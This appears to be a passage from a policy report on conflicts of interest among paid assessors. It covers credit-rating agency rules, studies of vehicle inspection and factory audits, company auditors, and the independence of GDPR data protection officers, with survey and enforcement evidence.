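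The Senate approved the amendment in May 2010, but House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study. The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and submitted its *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, according to its list of *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The staff described the arguments on both sides and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never adopted a system for assigning raters.

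Critics worried that agencies would have less reason to do good work if they were guaranteed a share of it, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement. A board that rewarded accuracy might also have to wait years for enough defaults to measure accuracy. Banks could still have bought additional ratings, so opinion shopping would have continued, but investors would always have had one rating from an agency the bank did not pick.

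These objections are reasonable, but no one has tested them on credit ratings. The amendment's history shows how hard it was to get assignment adopted, but it offers little evidence of whether assignment would have worked. Gujarat provides better evidence on that question, though for a kind of assessment that is much easier to check than a credit rating.

### Rotation and competition in the European Union

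The European Commission proposed in 2011 to make most issuers change their rating agency every few years. Governments and the European Parliament narrowed the proposal, and the 2013 law applies only to re-securitisations, which are securities built from pieces of other securitised deals. An agency may rate new re-securitisations of loans from the same lender for no more than four years. It must then wait as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, before rating more of them. Small agencies are exempt.

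Investors had largely stopped buying re-securitisations by the time the EU introduced its rotation rule. When the Commission reviewed the law in 2016, it had too few deals to judge the effect of rotation and did not extend the rule to other products. Since 2019 the EU has banned most re-securitisations. The EU's experience therefore provides almost no evidence on whether rotation makes ratings more accurate.

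The 2013 law also tried to help smaller agencies. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider one with no more than 10 per cent of the market, and must record its decision if it does not hire one. S&P, Moody's and Fitch have still held around nine tenths of the market, according to yearly calculations by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which has supervised agencies since 2011. The small effect is unsurprising, because an issuer can comply by recording its decision not to hire a smaller agency.

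Smaller agencies made more progress in parts of the American market, where there was no such rule. The SEC (2025) reported that the three largest agencies' share of all outstanding ratings fell from 98.8 per cent in 2007 to 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023. Government debt accounts for about three quarters of these ratings, so the overall share obscures larger shifts in other categories. The three largest agencies had 67 per cent of ratings on asset-backed securities. In the first half of 2024, DBRS rated 46 per cent of new American mortgage-backed securities by value and KBRA rated 42.5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for S&P and 13 per cent for Moody's. These shares total more than 100 per cent because several agencies can rate the same deal.

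These smaller agencies may have gained market share because investors came to trust them, or because banks found their standards easier to meet. Market share figures don't show which, so they aren't evidence that the agencies' ratings are good. Neither European nor American regulators have shown that the new competition made ratings more accurate.

Established agencies also have an advantage that hiring rules don't remove. According to the SEC, many investment funds' guidelines specify ratings from the big three, and some bond indices accept ratings only from certain agencies. An issuer that hires a newcomer instead may find fewer buyers for its bonds.

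The EU also limits who can own an agency. An investor generally may not own 5 per cent or more of each of two agencies, and an agency may not rate a company if the same shareholder owns at least 10 per cent of both. ESMA fined Fitch companies about €5.1 million in 2019 over ratings of companies whose boards included a large Fitch shareholder. In 2021 it fined Moody's companies €3.7 million for breaches involving shareholders' conflicts of interest. ESMA did not have to prove that any rating was too high, so the fines show that the agencies broke the rules but not that the ownership ties affected their judgement.

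Since 2013, investors and issuers in the EU have been able to claim damages from a rating agency that broke the rules deliberately or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. Investors must also prove that they reasonably relied on the rating, and national law defines gross negligence. Such claims have been rare, so there is little EU evidence to compare with the American experience of liability.

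### What inspectors find

Dodd-Frank requires SEC staff to examine every registered credit-rating agency each year. The first round found that some agencies failed to follow their own methods or manage conflicts of interest adequately, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)*. In 2013, four smaller agencies had not separated their analysts from their business staff, the trade publication Carrier Management (2013) reported. Between 2016 and 2021, examiners recorded 487 apparent violations across the industry, according to the news site HousingWire. About 56 of these (11.5 per cent) involved conflicts of interest.

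Such counts are a poor guide to whether conflicts became rarer. Examiners pick files partly by risk, so they may find more problems because they have learned where to look. The violations also differ greatly in importance. The SEC's January 2025 report includes findings about both an online complaints process that was hard to use anonymously and an analyst who voted on a company's rating while owning its shares.

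That report covers examinations that ended in September 2024, in which eight of the ten registered agencies had at least one violation. The analyst with the shares worked for one of the big three agencies, which self-reported the case, held a new vote and eventually dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, a senior employee who helped sell ratings told an analyst that many ratings needed action, and the agency then hurriedly called a committee meeting to act on them. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but gave the employee a warning and extra training.

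A year earlier, examiners had criticised a small agency for a performance system that rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality. The agency dropped the system, but the examiners still saw weaknesses that could affect its ratings.

Some of the rules address problems that researchers had found in pre-crisis ratings. Griffin and Tang had shown that analysts often overruled their model in favour of weak deals. An agency must now record its reasons when its rating of an asset-backed security differs materially from the result of a model that played a substantial part in the decision. In the 2024 examinations, one large agency and one medium-sized agency had failed to keep such a record. After an employee leaves, agencies must also check whether a conflict of interest influenced certain ratings, and correct them if necessary. The studies of analysts' job moves suggest a similar remedy,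 although under this rule the agency reviews its own work.

In September 2024 the SEC also penalised six agencies, including the big three, for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. Such records matter to investigators because much of what the public knows about commercial pressure on analysts before 2008 comes from emails.

Better procedures could make ratings more accurate, but the examinations cannot establish whether they do. An agency could follow every procedure and still give ratings three notches too high. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings, and SEC staff do not assess the quality of ratings.

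### The limit on large clients

Since 2007, another part of Rule 17g-5 has limited an agency's dependence on one client by barring it from rating any client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC called this threshold "very high" when it adopted the rule. In the earlier example, Lehman Brothers was well below the limit but still large enough to make a false rating profitable.

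The limit mainly affects small agencies, and the SEC has sometimes relaxed it to help them grow. In 2011 and 2012 it gave temporary exemptions to KBRA and Morningstar Credit Ratings, and later extended each exemption twice. Both agencies were moving from charging investors to charging issuers, and argued that the limit would keep them from competing with the big agencies. They began with commercial mortgage securities, where a few banks arranged most deals. The SEC loosened a safeguard against the influence of large clients to increase competition, although the evidence that competition improves ratings is mixed.

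In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones the same exemption. An insurance company had asked the agency for an unusually large number of ratings by the end of 2025, which would push that client's share of the agency's revenue above 10 per cent. The SEC (2026) noted that Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007 and already had a wide range of clients. It also cited a 2022 settlement in which it found that the agency had wilfully broken the same rule. Egan-Jones had neither admitted nor denied the finding.

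The SEC was also concerned that most of the agency's work consists of private ratings. KBRA and Morningstar published their ratings of commercial mortgage securities, and other agencies often rated the same deals, but outsiders have little chance of noticing a mistake in a private rating. In the honesty condition, a large client who receives private ratings increases the gain from leniency (G) and reduces the chance of exposure (p).

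Egan-Jones argued that the request was unlikely to happen again, and publicly criticised the refusal, as Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported. An exceptional order creates less dependence than a regular one because the client has less future business to withdraw. But the agency had an incentive to describe the order as exceptional, and the client could still reward the agency with more work.

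The SEC also had doubts about the agency's capacity. Egan-Jones wanted to regain its registration to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, which it had lost more than a decade earlier. The SEC questioned whether it had the money and management to produce ratings consistently "with integrity" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). Egan-Jones said that about 20 analysts had rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 (Alternative Credit Investor, *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability*, 2026). That is about 150 deals per analyst, or three a week, which would leave little time for each deal even if the analyst had no wish to please clients. The SEC issued an order on 12 August, and the next day Egan-Jones (2026) outlined its "path to registration", which implies that it did not yet have the registration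 it wanted.

Insurance regulators have begun to check the ratings themselves. In August 2024 a task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners approved a process for deciding whether an agency's rating is a reasonable assessment of a security's risk. If it is not, the association's staff can use their own assessment instead when calculating how much capital the insurer needs. A lenient rating that the staff replaced would not lower the insurer's capital requirement, which reduces the reason to pay for one. The staff could also be wrong, so a fair test of the process would compare both the agency's ratings and the staff's assessments with later defaults.

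## Records of vehicle, factory and company audits

Outsiders can study many records of car and factory inspections, but few of the work of data protection officers and compliance consultants. Inspectors make thousands of similar decisions, and their records often show who made each one, who paid, and whether the same person had been there before. Researchers have used these records to study how competition, long client relationships and team make-up affect an assessor's strictness.

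The records rarely include a second measurement like Gujarat's back-checks. A garage that passes nearly every car may be lenient, or its customers may look after their cars. To tell these apart, researchers need a comparison in which leniency would change the results but the condition of the cars or factories would not.

### Garages that test their customers' cars

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 American states that license competing private firms to inspect vehicles, 11 that run their own stations, one that does both and one that licenses a private monopoly. They found that the number of emissions results drops sharply just above the legal limit, a pattern much like the one in Gujarat's audit reports. When a state tightened its limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

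In New York, private garages test vehicles and the state sets the price. From 2007 to 2010 it was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the state. A customer's repairs are worth far more. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that servicing and repairing one Jeep model costs over $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such income as gross profit. Drivers were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. Most of the gain from a false pass (G in the honesty condition) therefore comes from side business in servicing and repairs. A garage could also fail a car to sell the repair, but the driver could have the car fixed and retested elsewhere.

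Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. About 93 per cent of cars passed, and each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. For every 100,000 cars tested, one more rival would mean that 70 to 90 of the roughly 7,000 that would normally fail would pass.

Garages in areas with many competitors might simply test cleaner cars, so the researchers controlled for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also looked at 442 garages whose owners, such as a police department or an electricity company, used them to test only their own vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

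Another check uses a difference in the testing rules for older and newer cars. The test reads the car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes just beforehand. Erasing them also resets several monitors, which aren't ready again until the car has been driven for a while. A car built between 1996 and 2000 could pass with two monitors unready, but a newer car could have only one, so this kind of cheating was harder with newer cars. An extra rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Cleaner cars or better service would not obviously produce that pattern. But older cars also fail more often, which gives a garage more chances to be lenient, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

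New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Each rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.22 points more than it raised an established garage's. But with no rivals nearby, new garages' pass rates were almost a point lower. On these figures, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals, and the average garage had fewer than two. New garages could not attract customers with a lower price, and about 40 per cent stopped testing within a year. This fits Jeon and Lovo's argument about newcomers that must build a reputation quickly.

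Licensing and inspections did not remove the problem. New York's motor vehicle department made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, at least one per garage. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### The first competitor

One more rival garage had a tiny effect in New York, even though earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York had estimated that garages falsely passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, suggest that New York's garages already faced so much competition that many were lenient, so another rival made little difference. By their explanation, the larger change should come when a monopoly gets its first competitor.

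Barahona and colleagues could test this in Chile, because the government there decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. About half of the study's more than 50 local markets had a single firm. In 13 markets, the government added a competitor between 2013 and 2024, usually because the number of vehicles had grown. They used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old and followed the same cars and stations over time.

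Cars were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the full inspection at the existing station after a competitor arrived. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so the station rejected about half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where the existing station had been a monopoly, and further competitors added little. The researchers also found almost no effect when they applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, where several firms already competed.

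The cars had not become cleaner. Air pollution near the affected stations rose by about 20 per cent, a large rise for a five-point change in the pass rate. Traffic growth may explain some of the rise, since it was the main reason for adding stations, but it does not explain why the same ageing cars began to pass more often. Pass rates also started rising at least six months before the new station opened, when the existing station already knew a rival was coming and had reason to build a reputation for easy passes.

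Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to one testing firm, chosen by competitive tender. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31 per cent higher than they would be under such monopolies, though this is a rough calculation, not an observed change. Monopolies might offer worse service, but the researchers found no sign that competition had improved it, apart from inspections that were 26 per cent shorter and may have been less careful. Their second choice is to assign each car to a station and charge drivers who want to switch. Both options would stop drivers from looking for a lenient station, just as randomly assigning auditors stopped factories in Gujarat from choosing lenient ones. A monopoly station would still depend on the government to renew its concession, so the tests would be honest only if the government wanted them to be.

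### Inspectors who change employer

A regulator could deal with leniency by removing dishonest inspectors if it comes mainly from personal character, but if it comes from the employer, their replacements would soon behave the same way. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, examined this with records of more than three million vehicle tests in the cities of a northern US state in 2003 and 2004. They followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one garage and carried out about 868,000 of the tests. They measured each garage's leniency using only the results of these inspectors' co-workers.

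Inspectors who moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 points higher raised their own pass rate by about 1.8 points. The increase was about 4 points at large garages and 1.2 at small ones. Inspectors who did more than 1,000 tests over the two years changed their pass rates much less than those who did fewer.

The change seems to have come almost at once, since the researchers found no difference between the first month in a job and later months. They concluded that the garage had affected inspectors' behavior more than their beliefs. An inspector who slowly came to see false passes as normal would have changed more gradually.

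Inspectors choose where they work, and one who had decided to be more lenient might look for a garage that welcomed it. Pierce and Snyder acknowledged that their method could not rule this out. They did control for differences in testing equipment, using readings from nearly new cars, which almost always pass. The estimate may also be too low. Many garages had only one or two inspectors, so chance has a large effect on the measure of a garage's leniency, which tends to hide part of a real effect.

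*Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, which used tests by several thousand licensed inspectors, reports that inspectors who cheated kept their jobs longer, as did employees of garages that cheated. One possible reason is that garages that please their customers are more profitable and so can offer more stable jobs.

### Who finds violations in factories

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to check their suppliers' working conditions. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified against a respected labour standard just weeks earlier. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them.

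*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety. The researchers compared each factory with itself, so consistently dangerous or well-run factories could not distort the results. They also allowed for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems after each one.

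| Difference between audits of the same factory | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |

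More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference, so training in auditing, such as how to spot a falsified payroll, seems to matter more than general education.

A factory's conditions could still have changed between audits, but that would explain the results only if conditions tended to be better when particular kinds of team visited. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes that pattern less likely. The result for female auditors may reflect access to information more than strictness. Most workers in these industries were women, and auditors said that female workers spoke more openly to other women.

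The result on payment supports the concern about clients who pay their assessors, but the effect is only about 8 per cent. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so the factories had less influence than the plants in Gujarat that hired their own auditors. It is also unclear why the payer changed at a given factory. Short and colleagues' interviews suggested that the decision was unrelated to the factory's record, but brands might have made suppliers pay once they had come to trust them.

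No one re-inspected these factories, so a longer list of violations is not necessarily more accurate. An inexperienced auditor might list trivial faults to appear thorough. But the results for training and experience suggest that the extra violations were mostly real, since better-prepared auditors should make fewer such mistakes.

### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

Short and colleagues found that returning auditors recorded 4 per cent fewer violations. They may have grown friendly with the managers or looked in the same places as last time. In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023), Palmarozzo worked with Short and Toffel to separate the effect of changing the individual auditor from that of changing the audit firm. They used 11,099 audits of 3,289 factories that supplied one retail brand between 2007 and 2017. They counted only new violations, which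 averaged 4.6 per audit, so that a factory's failure to fix old ones would not make its latest auditor look strict.

Compared with audits in which the same firm returned with a different lead auditor, audits in which the lead auditor also returned found about 1.5 fewer new violations, and audits by a different firm found about 1.1 more. So changing the firm had an effect beyond that of changing the auditor. Colleagues share training and habits, and may all search the same parts of a factory. But some of the extra violations may be old problems that the new firm recorded under a different heading.

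A drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn how the factory works. Managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending someone who knew the site made an audit quicker and cheaper. Another chapter by Palmarozzo found that audits of management systems recorded fewer violations when auditors worked remotely, but that the drop was smaller for teams that had made more earlier visits in person. Familiarity can therefore help an assessor find violations, though it can also make the assessor more lenient. A DPO's advice depends even more on knowing the client, so replacing DPOs often could do more harm than rotating factory auditors. If the main benefit of rotation is a fresh view, an occasional review by a second assessor might provide it without removing the first.

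The brand in Palmarozzo's data chose the auditors and paid for every audit, which removed the factories' direct influence. The brand's own employees still found about 2.2 more new violations per audit than outside auditors did, against an average of 5. The researchers matched similar audits for this comparison because the brand tended to send its own staff to factories with worse records. Outside auditors also found about 0.8 more new violations per audit in countries where the brand used its own staff for some of the work.

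Outside firms may have saved time by looking less carefully, as a rating agency might if it were paid in advance. The brand could check their work more easily, or replace them, where it had its own staff nearby. But the countries where it used both kinds of auditor may have differed from the others in other ways. A brand's employees also have a conflict of interest if the brand profits from cheap and dangerous production, so these results apply best to a brand that wants to know about violations.

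In a third chapter, Palmarozzo found that factories were more likely to fix the violations found in audits when they sold more of their output to the brand that audited them, and when that brand had more alternative suppliers. As in Gujarat, audits led to more improvement where someone could penalise a factory for doing nothing.

### Auditors of company accounts

Auditing company accounts is the oldest large market for paid assessors. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers. The act also banned auditors from selling audit clients certain services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, and required the partner in charge to step aside after five years. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board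 (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms. Because Congress made these changes together, simply comparing audits before and after 2002 cannot show which of them worked.

Whether companies should have to change audit firms, and not just audit partners, remains disputed. The PCAOB asked for comments on the idea in 2011 but later dropped it, while the EU has required most listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 2016. Palmarozzo cites several studies in which long relationships with clients weakened individual auditors' work. She also quotes Clive Lennox's 2014 review of the research on changing firms, which concluded that "we still do not have a clear idea" whether a mandatory rule would make audits better or worse. The factory results support changing firms, but learning a multinational's accounts takes far longer than learning the layout of a factory, and the laboratory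 findings on rotation leave out most of the time a new firm would need.

The case for limiting consulting is stronger. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a review by Short and Toffel of studies on financial auditors, factory auditors and inspectors in government programmes. Assessors were more lenient when they had a chance to sell the client other services, were paid directly by the client, faced more competition, had a long relationship with the client or were poorly trained. The chance of a future sale may be enough to create a conflict of interest, so requiring auditors only to disclose past consulting fees would miss part of the problem. A ban on consulting for audit clients removes that chance, but may also deprive clients of advice from the firm that knows their accounts best.

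The PCAOB's inspections are the closest equivalent to back-checks in this market. The 2002 act required yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspections at least every three years for the rest. Listed companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so no company can withhold money over an unwelcome finding. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

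PCAOB inspectors review the auditor's files and do not audit the company again. A fault usually means that the auditor signed off without enough evidence, and the accounts may still be correct. Later corrections to published accounts are a more direct check on accuracy, but the number of corrections could rise at first even as audits improve. This could happen if inspections make auditors stricter and they uncover old errors.

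## Surveys and enforcement cases on data protection officers

Unlike vehicle inspection results, which are recorded for every car, a DPO's advice mostly stays inside the client's organisation. Most of the evidence on DPOs therefore comes from regulators' surveys of DPOs and their clients, and from the few disputes that reached an authority or a court. We can learn much more from it about how organisations treat their DPOs than about whether the DPOs' advice was right.

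### The rules and how they apply to an outsider

The rules on data protection officers (DPOs) are in Articles 37 to 39 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 37 requires a DPO to have expert knowledge. Article 39 requires the DPO to advise and monitor the organisation and to cooperate with the data protection authority. Most of the safeguards are in Article 38, and they cover both internal and external DPOs, according to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Position of the Data Protection Officer*.

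| Safeguard | What the client must do | Weak point with an outside DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Let the DPO decide how to carry out the tasks | The client negotiates the contract |
| No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Keep a DPO who gives unwelcome advice | The contract can expire |
| Access to top management | Have the DPO report directly to it | The DPO is rarely in the building |
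| Adequate resources | Provide time, money, training and access to data | The DPO divides the time among many clients |
| No conflicting duties | Check that the DPO's other tasks are compatible | The DPO may sell the client other services |

The main official guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later endorsed. Under these guidelines, a client may not tell a DPO what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint or whether to consult the authority. Where the DPO is an outside firm, the client may not unfairly end the service contract because of the firm's work as DPO. The guidelines also protect the individuals in the firm who do that work. Without this protection, a client could keep the contract and ask the firm to send someone easier to deal with.

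The Working Party also warned that a conflict of interest may arise if an external DPO represents the client in court over data protection. A lawyer in court has to present the client's conduct as favorably as possible, but the same person, as DPO, may have told the client that the conduct was illegal. The guidelines do not impose a general ban.

Other roles conflict with a DPO's independence because they involve taking orders. One authority told the EDPB about an external DPO whose contract treated the DPO as a data processor, a contractor that handles personal data on the client's instructions. A company based outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may need a local representative to deal with authorities there. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the EDPB considers that role incompatible with serving as the company's external DPO.

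Financier Worldwide's *New DPO guidelines adopted by EU body* notes that the DPO is not personally responsible if the client breaks data protection law. This protects DPOs from being scapegoated, but it also means an outside firm risks little from the authority if its advice is too lenient. In the honesty condition, the loss from exposure (L) then consists mainly of lost customers and any contract claim by the client.

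### When a contract runs out

The GDPR sets no minimum length for a DPO's contract. The Working Party wrote that DPOs are more likely to act independently if they have stable contracts and strong guarantees against unfair dismissal, but left organisations to decide whether to offer them.

Suppose an outside DPO charges €1,000 a month on a one-year contract, and clients usually stay for five years. A client that leaves after the first year costs the DPO €48,000 in expected fees. The client would break the law by ending the contract early because of the DPO's criticism, but it can let the contract expire and hire someone else without giving a reason.

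A DPO could argue that a client's refusal to renew the contract was itself a penalty. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave this argument some support in 2022, when it held that Article 38 protects a DPO against any decision that ends the DPO's duties, disadvantages the DPO or amounts to a penalty, if the decision relates to the DPO's tasks. But the case concerned an employee's dismissal. An outside DPO would also have to prove why the client left, and the client could point to a cheaper offer. Suing one client might also deter others.

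It is unclear how many DPOs are in this position. In Spain, 58 per cent of respondents to the national survey said the DPO had a permanent relationship with the organisation. The Spanish authority thought many of the temporary appointments might be external, according to the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF DPO* (2024). The wider European survey asked how long appointments lasted, but some respondents gave the length of the contract and others gave the time the DPO had already served.

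The EU's own institutions follow a separate regulation that protects DPOs more strongly. An institution must normally appoint a member of its staff, and may use an outsider only if its size justifies this and it doesn't share a DPO with another institution. It can dismiss the DPO only if the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the job, and only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the institutions. These DPOs serve terms of three to five years and may be reappointed, so a DPO who hopes for another term still has a reason to avoid upsetting management. The Supervisor's December 2025 guidance describes the DPO as a "key internal safeguard" and covers both shared and external DPOs (EDPS, 2025).

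### Two rulings on employed DPOs

The 2022 ruling arose after the German company Leistritz in 2018 dismissed its DPO, who also ran its legal team. The dismissal was part of a reorganisation that would outsource legal advice and data protection work. German law allows an employer to dismiss an employee who serves as its mandatory DPO only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with the DPO's work. The German courts did not accept the reorganisation as such a reason.

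In Leistritz's case, the CJEU held that a country may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as the protection does not undermine the regulation's aims. A national rule could not, for instance, force an organisation to keep a DPO who had lost the necessary skills or was not doing the job properly. The German rule on dismissal concerns employment contracts, so it gives an outside DPO no right to have a service contract renewed.

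In the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the DPO was an employee who also chaired the works council, which represents the staff. His employer removed him as DPO after the regional data protection authority objected to him holding both roles. The court decided that a DPO has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, because the DPO would then have to review their own decisions. National courts must judge each case on its facts. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with serving as DPO.

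The X-FAB test also applies to external DPOs. A marketing agency that decides which customers a client should target, and with what data, could not properly serve as that client's DPO. The test is less useful for a law firm or consultancy that only advises, because such a firm may have a strong financial reason to please the client even though it makes no decisions about data.

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to establish why a DPO was dismissed. The University of Liechtenstein employed a man half-time as its DPO, on a permanent contract, and also as a researcher. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Written Observations* (2025), the university banned researchers from holding any other job there in December 2020 and gave him notice as DPO the following month. In its own *Written Observations* (2025), the university maintains that the ban was meant to promote junior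 scientists and was unrelated to his work as DPO. By 2025 the dispute had reached the EFTA Court, which interprets EEA law for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. An outside DPO whose contract expired would have had no dismissal to challenge.

### The European survey

In January 2024 the EDPB published the results of a survey by 25 data protection authorities, most of which used a shared questionnaire. The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. More than a third of the organisations replied, but only about one in eight DPOs did.

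Most of the results are averages or medians of national percentages, so each authority counts equally, even though one received 10,257 replies, more than all the others combined, and another only 10. Some authorities questioned a few organisations as part of a formal investigation, while others sent anonymous questionnaires to thousands. Answers about compliance were generally more favourable in the formal investigations, probably because those organisations had more to fear from an honest answer.

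DPOs also described their position less favourably than organisations did:

| Average of national results | Organisations' answers | DPOs' answers |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The organisation involves the DPO in data protection issues all the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |

Only two authorities surveyed both groups, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if organisations were describing themselves favourably, and organisations sent 86 per cent of the replies.

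Resources varied mainly between the public and private sectors. In the four surveys limited to private organisations, an average of 91 per cent of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66 per cent in the six limited to public bodies. There was a similar gap within one country, Belgium, where 61.3 per cent of public-sector respondents said resources were insufficient, compared with 33.3 per cent of private-sector respondents.

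Croatia's data protection regulator said the private sector took more interest in compliance because it feared fines and bad publicity. Croatian law does not let the regulator fine public authorities, and it reported that many of them gave data protection little time as a result. This supports the idea that an organisation is more likely to want a capable adviser when it would bear the consequences of a mistake. Tighter public budgets could also explain part of the difference.

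Many DPOs did work that they were also supposed to check. On average, 21 per cent of respondents said the DPO took part in decisions on using personal data, and 20 per cent said the DPO was responsible for making sure its use was lawful. In 36 per cent of cases the DPO drafted or carried out impact assessments, which examine the risks of a planned use of data. By law, the organisation must carry out these assessments and the DPO advises on the result.

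In the median country, 13.8 per cent of respondents said the DPO received instructions about the job. The share was above 20 per cent in eight countries, including Croatia, where it was 35.3 per cent. Some of these instructions may have been for a DPO's other job, since fewer than half of the DPOs worked full-time in the role. In four countries, at least 30 per cent of respondents said that nobody expected the DPO to report regularly to top management. Where DPOs did report, they most often did so once or twice a year.

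On average, 70 per cent of the DPOs were on the organisation's staff. The EDPB did not break down its findings on resources, conflicting tasks, instructions or reporting lines by whether the DPO was internal or external. The way the authorities collected answers would also complicate such a comparison, because a DPO with 50 clients might appear once in a survey of DPOs and up to 50 times in a survey of organisations.

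The Spanish survey comes closest to a survey of external DPOs, because 86 per cent of its respondents were not staff members. Respondents were fairly positive about their resources, but the Spanish authority worried that some organisations had hired an external DPO to meet the legal requirement on paper, without involving the DPO in their work. This could help explain the positive answers, since a DPO whom the client seldom consults may well have enough time for the job.

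### One DPO, many clients

Several of the authorities' reports in the EDPB's collection describe DPOs who serve many organisations. Hungary's authority knew of DPOs appointed by more than 100 organisations and thought they most likely could not do the job properly. A DPO who worked 1,700 hours a year and spent none of them on training, travel or finding new clients could give each of 100 clients 17 hours, or about two working days.

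In August 2023, the Belgian authority found that 120 hours a year was not enough for a municipality's external DPO, given how much data the municipality held and how many people it concerned. The DPO also had little or no direct contact with top management. At 120 hours per client, one person could serve about 14 such municipalities, which would be too many by the authority's standard. A small clinic might need far less time, so a simple limit on the number of clients would be a poor rule. The EDPB instead recommends that organisations check how many clients an external DPO already has.

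The authority found that the municipality had broken the law in how it appointed and monitored the DPO and in the conditions it provided. This follows from the GDPR, which requires the client to give the DPO time and access. But a provider that wins work by offering too few hours is partly responsible, and may have dozens of similar contracts that no authority has examined.

A fairly large number of Danish municipalities had outsourced the role, often to law firms that served several of them. Some of these firms also gave them other advice and handled their legal cases. The Danish authority opened an investigation into whether the municipalities had arrangements to keep the DPOs independent. In India, ratings were more generous when the rater had similar side business with the client, but nobody has measured whether such business affects a DPO's advice.

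Italy's authority had already inspected companies that provide DPO services to public bodies, and it used its findings to write its 2021 guidelines on choosing an external DPO and avoiding conflicts of interest. Cyprus's authority suggested that companies acting as DPO for several organisations assign a dedicated person to each client.

Employees can also have too many organisations to look after. One Italian business group appointed a single DPO for 53 subsidiaries. France's authority, the CNIL, found that shared DPOs, who can be employees or outsiders, were more often short of time. Some employees have very little time even for one organisation. In Croatia, being DPO was an additional task for 83 per cent of respondents, and 31 per cent could give it less than 5 per cent of their working hours. Some received no extra pay.

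### Fines for conflicting jobs

Many enforcement actions concern whether an organisation has a DPO. In May 2022, for example, the CNIL ordered 22 cities to appoint one, and Ireland's authority found that 77 of almost 250 public bodies might be breaking the rules on appointment. Such breaches are much simpler to prove than a DPO's lack of independence.

Luxembourg's authority looked more closely at what DPOs did, opening 25 audits of public and private organisations in 2018. It later published decisions on matters such as how far each organisation involved its DPO. Most fines were under €20,000. The audits checked whether organisations had the right arrangements, not whether internal or external DPOs gave better advice.

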